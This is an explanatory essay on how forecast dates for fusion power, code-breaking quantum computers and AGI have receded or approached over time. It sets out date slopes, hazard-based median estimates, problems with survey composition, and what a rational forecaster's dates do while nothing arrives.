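# Constant and shrinking forecast horizons in fusion, quantum computing and AGI predictions

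## Three technologies said to be always decades away

"Fusion is 30 years away and always will be" is an old joke about nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. Physicists have been trying to generate electricity from it since the middle of the twentieth century, and no fusion plant yet supplies a grid. Taken literally, the joke means that experts push back their expected date for fusion power by a year every year, so the expected wait never gets shorter. People say much the same about quantum computers powerful enough to break the encryption that protects internet traffic, and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Since about 2020, though, forecasters have moved their AGI dates much closer, and it is an open question whether that makes AGI a different sort of case.

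### Where the joke comes from

Nobody seems to know who first joked that fusion is always decades away. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* (2026) traces two early remarks but no origin. A researcher's testimonial from the 1960s put fusion 50 years off, and a 1986 conference panel put it 25 to 30 years off. The earliest printed example in Barry Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, an entry in an online collection of sayings, comes from *BusinessWeek* in 1990. In it, the physicist Robert Park repeats the line as something people had already been saying and adds that the wait now looks more like 60 years. Popik thinks the form came from an older joke that Brazil is the country of the future and always will be.

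In the 1970s, physicists were already calling fusion a very reliable science because a reactor was always 20 years away, according to *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

The number of years in the joke about fusion varies with the teller. The Wilson Quarterly's *On Fire for Fusion*, which summarized a 1996 article by three laser-fusion researchers, suggests that critics in the 1990s were saying 20. A 2006 newsgroup post in Popik's collection has 40. In Slashdot's *MIT Fusion Researchers Answer Your Questions*, a reader used 50, and the researchers replied that they had heard that version more often than they cared to admit. Gizmodo's headline has 10. Because the number varies, the joke is poor evidence of what anyone actually forecast. Establishing that requires dated statements and some vocabulary for describing them.

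### Forecast date, horizon and median

Suppose builders are redoing a couple's kitchen. On 1 January the couple think it as likely as not that the builders will finish by 1 July. Their forecast date is 1 July, and their horizon, the time between making the forecast and that date, is six months. If on 1 April they change the forecast to 1 October, the date has slipped three months in three months and the horizon is still six months. If that pattern continues, the kitchen will always be half a year away. If they instead change it to 1 August, the date has still slipped, but the horizon has shrunk to four months. A project can therefore be delayed repeatedly without always being the same length of time from completion.

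The couple's "as likely as not" date is a median, with half of their probability before it and half after. The median can differ a lot from the average. Builders might finish a month early or a year late, and the long tail of delays makes the average later. If the firm might go bankrupt and never finish the kitchen, there is no sensible average date, but there is still a median as long as the chance of ever finishing is above one half. Forecasters of big technologies often don't say whether they mean a median, a best case or a target, which makes their forecasts hard to compare later.

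Early remarks about fusion do not follow a single pattern. Homi Bhabha, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, predicted at a 1955 conference that fusion would generate electricity in a couple of decades. At the next conference, a couple of years later, a journalist asked him how much longer it would take. His answer, according to Modern Power Systems, was "Twenty minus two", so his predicted date had not changed.

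Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* includes a February 1968 forecast by the fusion researcher David Rose. He thought full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 to reach the grid, which gives a range of 1993 to 2003. The 1986 panel's forecast of 25 to 30 years gives 2011 to 2016. The midpoint moved about 15 years later in 18 years, which is close to the constant horizon in the joke. But another forecast from the 1960s said 50 years, and comparing the panel's forecast with that one shows no slippage, because both point to the 2010s, as Gizmodo notes. The amount of slippage depends on which 1960s forecast is chosen.

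Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with 60 years in and around the field, gives a gloomier version in *Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022). He remembers that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programs were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and 30 years away when they were 30. If he is right, the forecast date moved two years later with each calendar year. This rate, the date slope, is 0 for Bhabha, 1 for the joke and 2 for Turchi. Turchi is recalling many briefings, though, and did not count them.

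People also remember promises better than refusals to promise. At the 1964 World's Fair in New York, General Electric staged a fusion demonstration that left many visitors believing fusion electricity was at hand. A year later, according to *When fusion was (almost) there*, published by ITER, the international fusion project in France, the company privately judged that an economically successful plant was unlikely in the foreseeable future. And people stop telling the joke that a technology is always 30 years away once the technology arrives. Turchi says engineers used to tell it about electric rocket propulsion, which many spacecraft now use. So even when predicted dates really have receded for decades, that doesn't prove the technology will never arrive.

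### What would count as arrival

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. The usual fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach roughly 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons that would melt any solid container. Reactor designers either hold the plasma in magnetic fields or crush a fuel pellet, usually with lasers, so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, announced a shot that released more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. Physicists call this scientific gain. It leaves out the electricity the lasers drew, which was about a hundred times the energy the fusion released. Engineering gain counts all the energy the plant consumes.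 The milestones after that are a demonstration plant, the first to send fusion electricity to a grid, and a commercial plant, the first to sell it as a business. These milestones are far apart. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory told Gizmodo that the California lasers fire one to three times a day, while a power plant would need about ten shots a second. A forecast of "fusion" can therefore refer to scientific gain, which has been achieved, or to electricity generation, which has not.

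A quantum computer stores information in qubits, physical systems that can sit in a combination of 0 and 1. A quantum program makes these combinations interfere, so that wrong answers tend to cancel and right ones to reinforce each other. This helps enormously with a few problems, though not with most computing. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that one of those problems is splitting large numbers into their prime factors. RSA, a widely used form of public-key encryption, depends on nobody being able to do that for the numbers it uses. But qubits are error-prone, and engineers have to combine many faulty ones to get a single reliable one. In 2019 Google announced that its 53-qubit chip had taken 200 seconds to do a calculation that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM replied that a supercomputer could do it in two and a half days. The calculation had no practical use.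 Security officials worry about a more capable machine, a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), usually taken to mean one that can break RSA-2048, the version with 2,048-bit keys, within 24 hours. Whoever builds one may have reasons to keep it secret, so the public might learn when it arrived only years afterward.

AGI is the hardest of the three to define, because the term describes a level of ability and AI systems don't acquire abilities in the order that people do. A program beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before any program could hold a decent conversation. Each survey and forecasting platform writes its own definition of AGI. One forecaster might count it as here when a single system passes a fixed set of tests. Another waits for machines that can do every task a human worker can do, and more cheaply. A third waits until employers have automated all work, which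 could happen long after machines are able to do it, since customers, managers and regulators also influence adoption. Progress in fusion is easier to judge, because the stages come in a known order and the electricity produced can be measured. Tests for AGI measure general ability only indirectly, so a system may pass them and still lack the ability they were meant to detect.

A shifting definition of AGI can by itself produce a constant forecast horizon. A forecaster might say in 2005 that AGI will come in 2025, meaning that a machine will pass a particular set of tests. When a machine passes them in 2025, the forecaster decides that AGI really means the automation of all work and predicts that this will take another 20 years. The horizon is still 20 years, even though the original forecast was exactly right. Conversely, an easier definition can shorten the horizon when nobody has learned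 anything new about the technology. Two forecasts therefore belong in the same series only if they are about the same milestone.

### Why projects run late

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Kahneman's favorite example came from a team he was on in Israel that was writing a school course on decision-making. He asked each member to write down how long it would take, and the answers ran from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own estimate was in that range, how other such teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.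 Fusion researchers have been just as frank about their record. Post (1971), a leading American fusion physicist, conceded in *Fusion* that optimism in the field had led to "premature rejoicing", and listed himself among the optimists.

The standard remedy is to look at how long comparable projects took, but this can mislead forecasters too. For physicists in the 1950s, the obvious comparison was nuclear fission, which had gone from discovery to a working reactor in four years, as IFP notes. A researcher interviewed by Inside Science says people at the time thought fusion might take "like five years".

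The planning fallacy predicts that a technology will arrive later than its builders say, but by itself it does not predict a constant horizon. If a project will take 20 years and the team always expects the remaining work to take half as long as it will, they forecast ten years at the start, five years after ten, and two and a half after fifteen. Their forecast date slips from year 10 to year 15 to year 17.5, always too early, but the horizon shrinks throughout. In general, a team that underestimates the remaining time by a constant factor of *k* will see its date slip by 1 − 1/*k* years per year. The slip is half a year for *k* = 2 and 0.8 years for *k* = 5, and for any finite *k* it is less than the one year per year that a constant horizon requires.

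A forecast horizon may stay constant because the remaining work grows as fast as the team completes it, with each solved problem exposing another, or because the work stops. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan attributes the joke mostly to funding, which collapsed after oil prices fell in the late 1980s and left the American program stagnant for 20 years. If 30 years of work remain and nobody does any, "30 years away" stays correct. Turchi suggests that until a technology gets past its exploratory stage, enthusiasm can drive predictions more than the available facts do. Forecasts based on enthusiasm won't necessarily get shorter as the years pass.

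### Whether AGI is different

Since 2020, contrary to the joke, the typical forecast date for AGI has moved earlier, so the horizon has shrunk by more than the number of years that have passed. This may make AGI different in kind from fusion and code-breaking quantum computers, or it may only be a favorable period in the same sort of record.

Fusion has had promising periods before. Post wrote during one, soon after British scientists confirmed that a Soviet machine, the tokamak, could hold a hot plasma far better than its rivals, and he called the new results "heady stuff". More than half a century later, there is still no fusion power plant. A few years of approaching dates therefore can't settle whether AGI is getting closer, especially if the definition has loosened or different people are now making the forecasts. Asking similar people the same question over many years would give better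 evidence. It would also help to know how far a sensible forecaster's date should move when time passes and nothing arrives, since honest updating requires some slippage. If forecasters moved their AGI dates closer because machines kept reaching particular milestones sooner than they had predicted, enthusiasm is a much weaker explanation of the change.

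## How to measure whether a forecast date recedes

Two forecasts of the same milestone, made at different times, are enough to calculate how fast its expected date is receding. Let D(t) be the forecast date that someone gives at time t. The horizon is h = D − t, and the date slope b is the change in D divided by the time between the forecasts:

b = (D₂ − D₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The horizon h is the predicted date D minus the date of the forecast t, so if D has a slope of b, the horizon's slope is always b − 1. For the couple who postponed their kitchen's completion by one month after three months of building, b was 1/3 and the horizon's slope was −2/3. If a technology's predicted date slips by eight months every year, its horizon still shrinks by four months a year.

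Suppose a forecaster in 2020 expects a technology in 2040. Her forecast in 2030 depends on b as follows.

| Date slope b | Forecast date in 2030 | Horizon in 2030 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (above 1) | 2055 | 25 years | The technology is further away than before |
| 1 | 2050 | 20 years | Constant horizon, as in the joke |
| 0.5 (between 0 and 1) | 2045 | 15 years | The date has slipped and the horizon has shrunk |
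| 0 | 2040 | 10 years | The date has held |
| −0.5 (below 0) | 2035 | 5 years | The date has moved earlier |

### Plotting forecasts against the calendar

This is easier to see on a chart with the time of each forecast, t, on the horizontal axis and the forecast date, D, on the vertical axis, in the same units. Forecasts of future events lie above the diagonal line D = t, and a point's vertical distance from the line is the horizon. Forecasts with a constant horizon run parallel to the diagonal. If the slope b is below 1, the forecasts get closer to the diagonal, even if the forecast dates are still getting later.

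Project managers use the same chart for ordinary deadlines, under the name milestone trend analysis. Oracle's *Milestone Trend Analysis Section* (2025), a help page for scheduling software, puts the reporting date on one axis and the milestone's finish date on the other. The Tasmanian Government's *Developing a Milestone History Monitor* (2008) gives fuller instructions, including the diagonal. At every review, the manager records and plots the date the team now expects to reach each milestone, then joins the points. In the worked example, a team expects on 1 January to complete a tender by 8 April. At the next three monthly reviews it expects 10 April, 22 April and 18 April, and it finishes on 14 April. The date slope is about 0.4 between the February and March reviews and about −0.1 between March and April. Over the full three months it is 0.1, so the slope over a single interval can be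 a poor guide even for a project that ran almost to plan.

The Tasmanian fact sheet also has a key to typical patterns, taken from a Philips Electronics manual via a 1996 course in Hobart. Very innovative projects often start with over-optimistic dates that settle down after a while. If one milestone slips and a later one that depends on it doesn't, the mismatch is worth investigating. In fusion, for example, a demonstration plant might slip by five years while the date for a commercial plant stays the same. Another pattern in the key most often means that nobody has replanned. This could also explain b = 0 in a long-range forecast, since a date can stay put because the forecaster was right or stopped checking.

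Software engineers have their own version, the slip chart. Harvey Mudd College's lecture slides *Software Development Project Management* use it for the first version of Microsoft Word for Windows, which was due after 365 days and took 1,880. Even with this notorious overrun, the average date slope was only (1,880 − 365)/1,880, or 0.81. If a technology is first forecast to arrive in h₀ years and actually takes T, the date has slipped by T − h₀ years in T years, so the average slope is 1 − h₀/T. It is therefore unfair to compare fusion's slope with the slopes of technologies that already exist, because any technology that has arrived must have an average slope below 1.

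The slides also measure how much warning people get of a delay. The managers of a project due on day 200 might announce on day 195 that it will finish 100 days late, on day 300. The date slope is 0 for the first 195 days, so someone who checked on day 190 would have found the project on schedule.

### When the forecast and the calendar would meet

If b stays the same from now on, it is possible to calculate when the technology will arrive. After s years the forecast date has moved from D to D + bs, and the calendar has moved from t to t + s. They meet when D + bs = t + s, which rearranges to

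s = (D − t)/(1 − b) = h/(1 − b)

If b = 0, the wait is h, as the forecaster expects. The wait is 2h if b = 0.5 and 10h if b = 0.9. If b is 1 or more, the forecasts never reach the diagonal.

In a hypothetical example, forecasters in 2000 expect a technology to arrive in 2030. In 2005 they expect it in 2034, in 2010 in 2037, and in 2015 in 2039. The date slips by four years, then three, then two, so b, the slippage per calendar year, falls from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.4, and the horizon shrinks from 30 years to 24. If the latest slope persists, the remaining wait is 24/(1 − 0.4) = 40 years and the technology arrives in 2055. If the average slope over the whole period persists instead (nine years in fifteen, or 0.6), the wait is 24/(1 − 0.6) = 60 years and the technology arrives in 2075. If the slippage keeps easing by a year per interval, the date moves once more, to 2040, and stays there. The four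 forecasts are compatible with all three arrival dates, and choosing among them requires some knowledge of why the date was slipping.

The launch of the James Webb Space Telescope tested a forecast extrapolated from past delays. In the summer of 2018, soon after NASA had postponed the launch again, the webcomic xkcd's *JWST Delays* plotted two decades of planned launch dates. The fitted line had a slope of about two-thirds and met the diagonal, where the planned launch date equals the current date, in late 2026. The telescope launched on 25 December 2021, about five years earlier than the line predicted and nine months later than 30 March 2021, NASA's planned date when the comic appeared. Between the comic and the launch, the date slope was about 0.2.

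Using only the latest slope would have been worse. The launch dates listed in Explain xkcd's *2014*, a fan wiki's page about the comic, went from 2019 to 2021 between 2017 and mid-2018. That is a slope of about 2, which implies that the telescope would never launch. A few years earlier, the same method would have predicted no further delay, because the planned year was 2018 in both 2011 and 2013. The wiki's editors note that unknowns should give way to ordinary engineering as a launch approaches, which is a reason to expect a high slope to fall. This reasoning applies less well to a technology whose builders are still finding out what the problems are.

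In the discussion under the wiki page, a reader listed opening dates for Berlin's new airport. In 2006 it was due to open in 2011, and in 2017 it was due to open in 2022. The horizon was five years both times, so the average slope was 1, though the horizon had shrunk to one year in between. But the reader had picked the latest date announced in each year. Someone else pointed out that by December 2017 the official date was October 2020, which is when the airport opened. Using that date lowers the slope from 1 to about 0.8.

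With a negative slope, the formula gives an arrival earlier than the forecasters' own date. Such a slope can't last long. If a date ten years away moves five years earlier every year, the gap shrinks by six years annually and closes in 20 months. By then, either the technology has arrived or the forecasters have stopped moving their date so fast. The result also depends heavily on the starting point of the fitted line. In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a 2023 post about dates on the forecasting site Metaculus, the slope was −5.5 and the line reached the present in October 2025, but starting from 2022 gave a slope of −16 and AGI by 31 October 2023.

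### Turning a probability into a date

Some surveys ask for a fixed-window probability, such as the chance of arrival within ten years, and get no date at all. Converting the answer into a median requires an assumption about the hazard, the chance that the technology arrives in the next year given that it hasn't arrived yet. The simplest assumption is that the hazard stays constant at a rate r. The chance of still waiting after n years is then e^(−rn). If the forecaster gives a probability p of arrival within n years, that chance must equal 1 − p, so

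r = −ln(1 − p)/n

The median wait, the time at which the chance of still waiting has fallen to one half, is ln 2/r, or about 0.69/r. Health economists use the same relation between rates and probabilities. *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the protocol for a Belgian study of delayed cancer care, applies it to published rates of relapse and survival.

A 20 percent chance within ten years corresponds to r = 0.022 and a median wait of 31 years. At 30 percent, the median is 19 years. If experts give the same probability for "the next ten years" in every survey, the converted horizon stays constant and b is 1, even though no expert has named a date.

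When probabilities are low, converting them to median dates turns a small change in an expert's opinion into a large change in the date. A 5% chance within ten years gives a median of 135 years, and a 6% chance gives 112, so raising the answer by one percentage point brings the median 23 years closer even though the expert's view has barely changed. If the question and the window have stayed the same, it is safer to compare the probabilities directly.

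Asking for probabilities over two time windows gives a much better estimate of the median arrival date than asking about one. Suppose an expert gives 20 percent within ten years and 60 percent within twenty. Under a constant hazard, the ten-year answer implies a median wait of 31 years and the twenty-year answer implies 15. The estimates differ because the expert thinks arrival is more likely in the second decade than in the first. With both answers, we know the median is between 10 and 20 years, because the probability passes 50 percent in that interval. The method used to estimate it more precisely hardly matters, since a straight line between the two answers gives 17.5 years and a constant hazard within the second decade gives 16.8.

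The choice of curve matters a great deal when both of an expert's answers are below 50 percent, because the median then lies beyond anything the expert was asked about. If the answers are 5 percent in ten years and 20 percent in twenty, a constant hazard gives a median of 135 years from the first answer and 62 from the second. A Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise over time, can match both answers and gives 34. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, which is also a flexible curve, to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the curves. Medians from this kind of fitting are reasonable estimates, but they depend on the shape of the curve when the respondents' answers are all below 50 percent.

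### Which records to trust

Researchers who study forecasting usually check each forecast once, against what happened. Kott and Perconti, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), describe an earlier study that counted a technology forecast as successful if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30 percent of the forecast horizon. Only 14 percent of forecasts for eleven or more years ahead met this standard. A technology that hasn't arrived has no outcome to check against. The date slope needs only repeated forecasts, though Kott and Perconti remark that such longitudinal data are rare.

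The best records come from the same people answering the same question repeatedly. If five experts in 2020 expect a technology in 2035, 2040, 2050, 2070 and 2080, their median is 2050. If the two most optimistic drop out by 2025 and the other three repeat their dates, the median becomes 2070, a date slope of 4, even though nobody has changed their mind. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, documented this problem of changing membership in a long-running survey of economists. They recommend following each forecaster separately. Researchers who want a single average should calculate it for a group whose members stay the same.

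Even a record that tracks individual forecasters can mislead. The 2026 post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individuals because a change in an aggregate may come entirely from a change in who is forecasting. But its author warns that people often use different definitions of AGI at different times, and had to guess at some of their uncertainty ranges. The post also groups the forecasts under four approximate dates, which makes the chart readable but is a bad basis for calculating slopes. If a forecaster brings a date two years closer, the slope is −3 years per calendar year when the forecasts were eight months apart and −6 when they were four months apart. Forecasters also read the same news and each other's work, so if a dozen of them shorten their horizons after the same product launch, that is much closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

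The next best method is to ask new people the same question. A survey that draws a fresh sample each time doesn't depend on earlier respondents staying interested, but the population may change, especially in a fast-growing field. Grace and colleagues recruited from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023. They found that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions, so the wider pool is unlikely to explain any change in the forecasts between those years.

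*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder version of the problem in the European Central Bank's survey of inflation forecasters. More than 130 people have taken part over nearly 25 years, more than half of them irregularly. The paper shows that averaging whatever answers come in can make the combined forecast jump when people join or leave. The gaps aren't random either, since forecasters who took part more often tended to make smaller errors. Filling a gap with someone's last answer ignores whatever has happened since. The paper's method instead estimates what a missing forecaster would now predict from the answers of those who did respond, using how closely their forecasts have tracked each other in the past. This is possible because the forecasters' errors are strongly correlated, which also means that even a large group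 can agree closely on a wrong forecast.

A survey's wording can change its forecast date, so it needs as much care as the sample. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, half of the respondents gave the probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist by certain years. The rest gave the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. The median forecast was 34 years away for the first group and 17 for the second. If a survey had asked for years and then, six years later, asked for probabilities, the switch alone could have added almost 3 to the date slope. The gap between questions about tasks and occupations was even larger. The date for automating all occupations was about 70 years later than the date for HLMI, though the two events sound nearly the same. The questions leading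 up to them also differed, and the researchers don't know what caused the gap.

Repeated surveys also tend to produce few data points. Suppose each survey's median could be off by five years in either direction. The change between two surveys could then be off by ten years. If the surveys are five years apart, the slope could be off by two years per year, enough to make a forecast date that hasn't moved appear to recede twice as fast as the calendar advances. If they are twenty years apart, the slope could be off by only half a year per year.

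A live forecasting platform can supply a new number every day, with a written question and fixed rules for deciding when the event has happened. But members choose when to join, update or leave, and they can usually see the current consensus before they answer. Each day's number is mostly the previous day's with a few revisions, so a thousand daily values contain far less information than a thousand separate surveys would.

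A line fitted to a series of forecast dates can look convincing even when there is no trend. Nelson and Kang, in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, studied random walks, series in which each value is the last one plus a random step with no preferred direction. They found that the usual statistical tests were strongly biased toward finding a trend. A straight line fitted against time appeared to explain about 44 percent of the variation regardless of the length of the series, so collecting more days of data doesn't solve the problem. Anyone calculating a slope from a platform's forecasts should choose the start date before looking at the chart, or at least try several start dates. It also helps to compare the platform's movement with the revisions of members who took part throughout.

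Quotations pooled from books, articles and speeches are the weakest evidence, but they may be the only evidence for early decades. Many are too vague to place on the chart. Open Philanthropy's review *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* includes a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast could have come true in quite different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Old forecasts also rarely include a confidence level. If one physicist says in 1970 that a reactor is possible by 1990 and another says in 1980 that one is likely by 2010, the apparent slope is 2, even though they might have agreed about both dates.

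Published forecasts also tend toward early dates. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, argues in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* that people are more likely to publish a surprising view than a dull one, and that those who expect a technology soon have more reason to write about it. Comparing public statements with surveys, the group estimates that this bias makes median AI dates less than a decade earlier. A constant bias would shift every date equally and leave b unchanged, but a researcher who combines early quotations with later survey results could create several years of apparent slippage just by changing the type of source.

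Collectors of quotations also tend to miss people who predict that something won't happen. AI Impacts notes that one collection of predictions included the man who bet that a computer would pass the Turing test, a conversational test of machine intelligence, by 2029, but left out the man who bet against him. Careful collecting can fix that, but it can't recover predictions that nobody wrote down. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the others have no reason to. If writers in every generation like to describe the world thirty years ahead, their published predictions will mostly fall within thirty years of publication. A collector who plotted them could find a constant horizon that came from the choice of subject, whatever the writers as a group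 believed.

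## What a sound forecast does while nothing arrives

An insurer who predicts the age at which a man will die must eventually raise the prediction if the man keeps living. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) works through this example with life spans that average about 75 years. A prediction of 75 is reasonable for a man of 18, 39 or 51. Once he reaches 75, a sensible insurer predicts that he will live several more years. The predicted date of death moves later even though the earlier prediction was reasonable. The same thing happens with technologies, so before accusing forecasters of bias, we need to know how far their dates should slip when all they have learned is that the technology hasn't arrived.

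### Why waiting makes the date later

Suppose a forecaster writes 100 equally likely arrival dates for a technology on cards and puts them in order. Her median is between the 50th and 51st cards. Ten of the dates pass without the technology arriving, so she throws those cards away. The median of the remaining 90 is between the original 55th and 56th cards. She has had no bad news about the technology and still considers the remaining dates equally likely. Her median moved later because waiting removes only the earliest cards, so waiting alone can never move it earlier.

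To find how fast it moves, let S(t) be the chance, judged at the start, that the technology still hasn't arrived at time t. If it hasn't, the new median date M is the time by which that chance will have halved:

S(M) = S(t)/2

Statisticians call the remaining wait, M − t, the median residual lifetime, and *reslife* (2023) describes software that calculates it for many standard curves. Differentiating both sides gives the date slope b, the number of years the date slips per calendar year. If f is the probability density of arrival, then f(M) × b = f(t)/2. The hazard is f divided by S, and S(M) is half of S(t), so

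b = (hazard now) / (hazard at the median date)

If the hazard is the same at both times, b is 1. If it rises as the builders get closer to a working machine, b is below 1. If it falls, b is above 1 and the expected wait gets longer.

### Three forecasters with the same starting date

Imagine three forecasters in 2020 who all give about 2040 as the median date for some technology, but for different reasons.

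One forecaster thinks the technology depends on a lucky discovery that is equally likely each year until it happens. With a constant hazard r, the probability S(t) that the technology has not arrived after t years is e^(−rt), which halves every ln 2/r years. A hazard of about 3.5 percent a year gives a median wait of 20 years, however long people have already waited. Physicists treat a radioactive atom the same way, and its expected decay correctly stays the same number of years away for as long as the atom survives.

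Another forecaster thinks the builders have a workable plan. Her probabilities form a bell curve centered on 2040 with a standard deviation of 10 years, which puts about two-thirds of them between 2030 and 2050. If 2040 comes with no arrival, the first half of the curve is ruled out, and her new median is the date with a quarter of the original curve beyond it. That date is 0.67 standard deviations past the center, or about 2047. Her median slips by less than two years in the 2020s and nearly five in the 2030s, an average date slope of about 0.3.

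The last forecaster thinks the hazard is constant but doesn't know what it is. She spreads her belief about the hazard λ over a gamma distribution with shape 1, whose density is c·e^(−cλ), where c is a number of years. For any particular λ, the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). Averaging over all the possible values gives

S(t) = ∫ c·e^(−cλ) · e^(−λt) dλ = c/(c + t)

Setting c/(c + M) equal to half of c/(c + t) gives M = c + 2t. The remaining wait is c + t, which grows by a year every year, and b is 2. The wait grows even though the technology has not become harder, because each year without an arrival is evidence that the hazard was low all along, and she lowers her estimate of it. To start with a median of 2040, she needs c = 20.

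| Year, with nothing yet | Constant hazard | Bell curve | Unknown hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2040 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 2030 | 2050 | 2042 | 2060 |
| 2040 | 2060 | 2047 | 2080 |
| 2050 | 2070 | 2054 | 2100 |
| 2060 | 2080 | 2063 | 2120 |

By 2060 the bell-curve forecaster should doubt the bell curve itself as well as her predicted date. In 2020 she gave a wait this long only about a 2 percent chance, while the constant-hazard forecaster gave it 25 percent and the unknown-hazard forecaster 33 percent. Someone who gave the three views equal weight in 2020 would by 2060 give the bell curve about 4 percent. A long wait is evidence against the assumption that a plan is nearing completion, so a sound forecaster may start with a slope well below 1 and end up with a higher one.

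People seem to handle these differences fairly well in daily life. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 350 undergraduates to predict totals from partial information, such as how long a congressman who had served 15 years would serve altogether. The students' typical answers followed different rules for different subjects. For life spans, the predicted total rose more slowly than the time elapsed, as with the bell curve. For terms in Congress, it was the time elapsed plus a constant. For time on hold with a box office, it was a multiple of the time spent waiting, about 1.3 in the best fit. The three patterns carry over to a physicist forecasting fusion, but the exact numbers don't, because the researchers' formulas assume that the person comes upon the process at a random moment, and the physicist may have followed it from the start.

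### Ten years away after ten years

The unknown-hazard case closely resembles Turchi's recollection that fusion was always as many years away as the research programs had been running. He calls this a self-similar problem, in which elapsed time is the only time scale.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, reach the same pattern through a puzzle about earthquakes. An imaginary region has had none in ten years, and two seismologists want the chance of another decade without one. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success on the next trial is (S + 1)/(n + 2) after S successes in n trials, where an earthquake counts as a success. One seismologist treats the decade as a single failed trial and gets 2/3. The other treats it as ten failed one-year trials and gets 11/21. The answer shouldn't depend on how they divide the time, and it approaches 1/2 as the trials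 get shorter. More generally, after T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T). The median remaining wait is therefore T, which is the gamma case with c = 0.

So the dates Turchi remembers are the ones a careful person who knew nothing about plasma would have given. This only partly defends the physicists, because they knew a great deal about plasma. In year 10, the careful person would also have warned funders that if there was still no reactor in year 20, the forecast would then be 20 more years. The promises, as Turchi remembers them, did not include that warning.

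The rule is also a poor guide early on. A year after a project starts, it gives an even chance of success within the following year, however hard the problem. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it in effect assumes one success that never happened, which makes very low hazards look unlikely, and that it does worst when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Choosing a larger c fixes this. If a first-year chance of about 1 percent seems right, c is about 100, and the median wait is 100 years at the start and 110 after ten years of failure. An Open Philanthropy report used a similar method for AGI, counting past years, researchers' working years and computing power as trials that could have produced AGI and didn't, and gave a chance of about 8 percent by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the simplest version treats each calendar year as a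 trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The forecaster has to supply the chance for the first year, and none of this reasoning takes into account what the machines can already do.

### What can move a date earlier

Waiting alone can't move a forecaster's median date earlier. If it moves earlier, she has either learned something besides the non-arrival or changed how she reasons about the evidence she already had. A group's median can also move earlier because its members have changed. The shift of AGI forecasts toward earlier dates since 2020 is therefore harder to dismiss than an equal shift toward later dates, because the passage of time alone would have pushed the dates later. The new dates could still be wrong, because people can overrate news or adopt a bad model.

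A forecaster may move her date later because time has passed without a result, or for another reason, such as a failed experiment or a budget cut. If the bell-curve forecaster moves her date from 2040 to 2042 during the 2020s, waiting explains the whole change. If she moves it to 2050, waiting explains only about two of the ten years. We can only separate these causes if we know the shape of her curve, and most published forecasts give a single date. An unchanged date becomes more suspicious as it approaches. By 2030 the bell curve has hardly moved, so a forecaster who still says 2040 may have been paying attention, but one who still says 2040 in 2039 probably hasn't been.

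A sound forecaster will probably have to postpone the date slightly, but a small chance of a very large error in the other direction balances this. If a technology has a 5 percent chance of arriving at the end of each year, the average wait is 20 years. After one year, there is a 95 percent chance that it hasn't arrived, and the average date slips by a year. There is a 5 percent chance that it has arrived, 19 years before the average date. The two possibilities cancel exactly (0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19).

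### The chance of arrival by a fixed year

This balance is easier to check with probabilities than with dates. If someone gives a 50 percent chance of arrival by 2040 but is sure she will say 60 percent next year whatever happens, she already has grounds for saying 60 and should say it now. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. Quantities calculated from the probability generally don't have it. The log-odds, a common way of rescaling probabilities, and the median date can both drift even when the forecaster is rational. A comment under *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* proves this for the log-odds.

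A martingale can still fall year after year. With the constant hazard in the table, the chance in 2020 of arrival by 2040 is 50 percent. There is a 29 percent chance that the technology arrives by 2030, which would raise that probability to 100 percent. If it hasn't arrived by then, the probability falls to 29 percent. The weighted average is still 50 percent, but anyone looking at a technology that hasn't arrived sees only the decline. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give an example in which the probability rises instead. A politician will win an election unless he commits a gaffe first. His chances rise slightly every day that he doesn't, and would drop to zero if he did.

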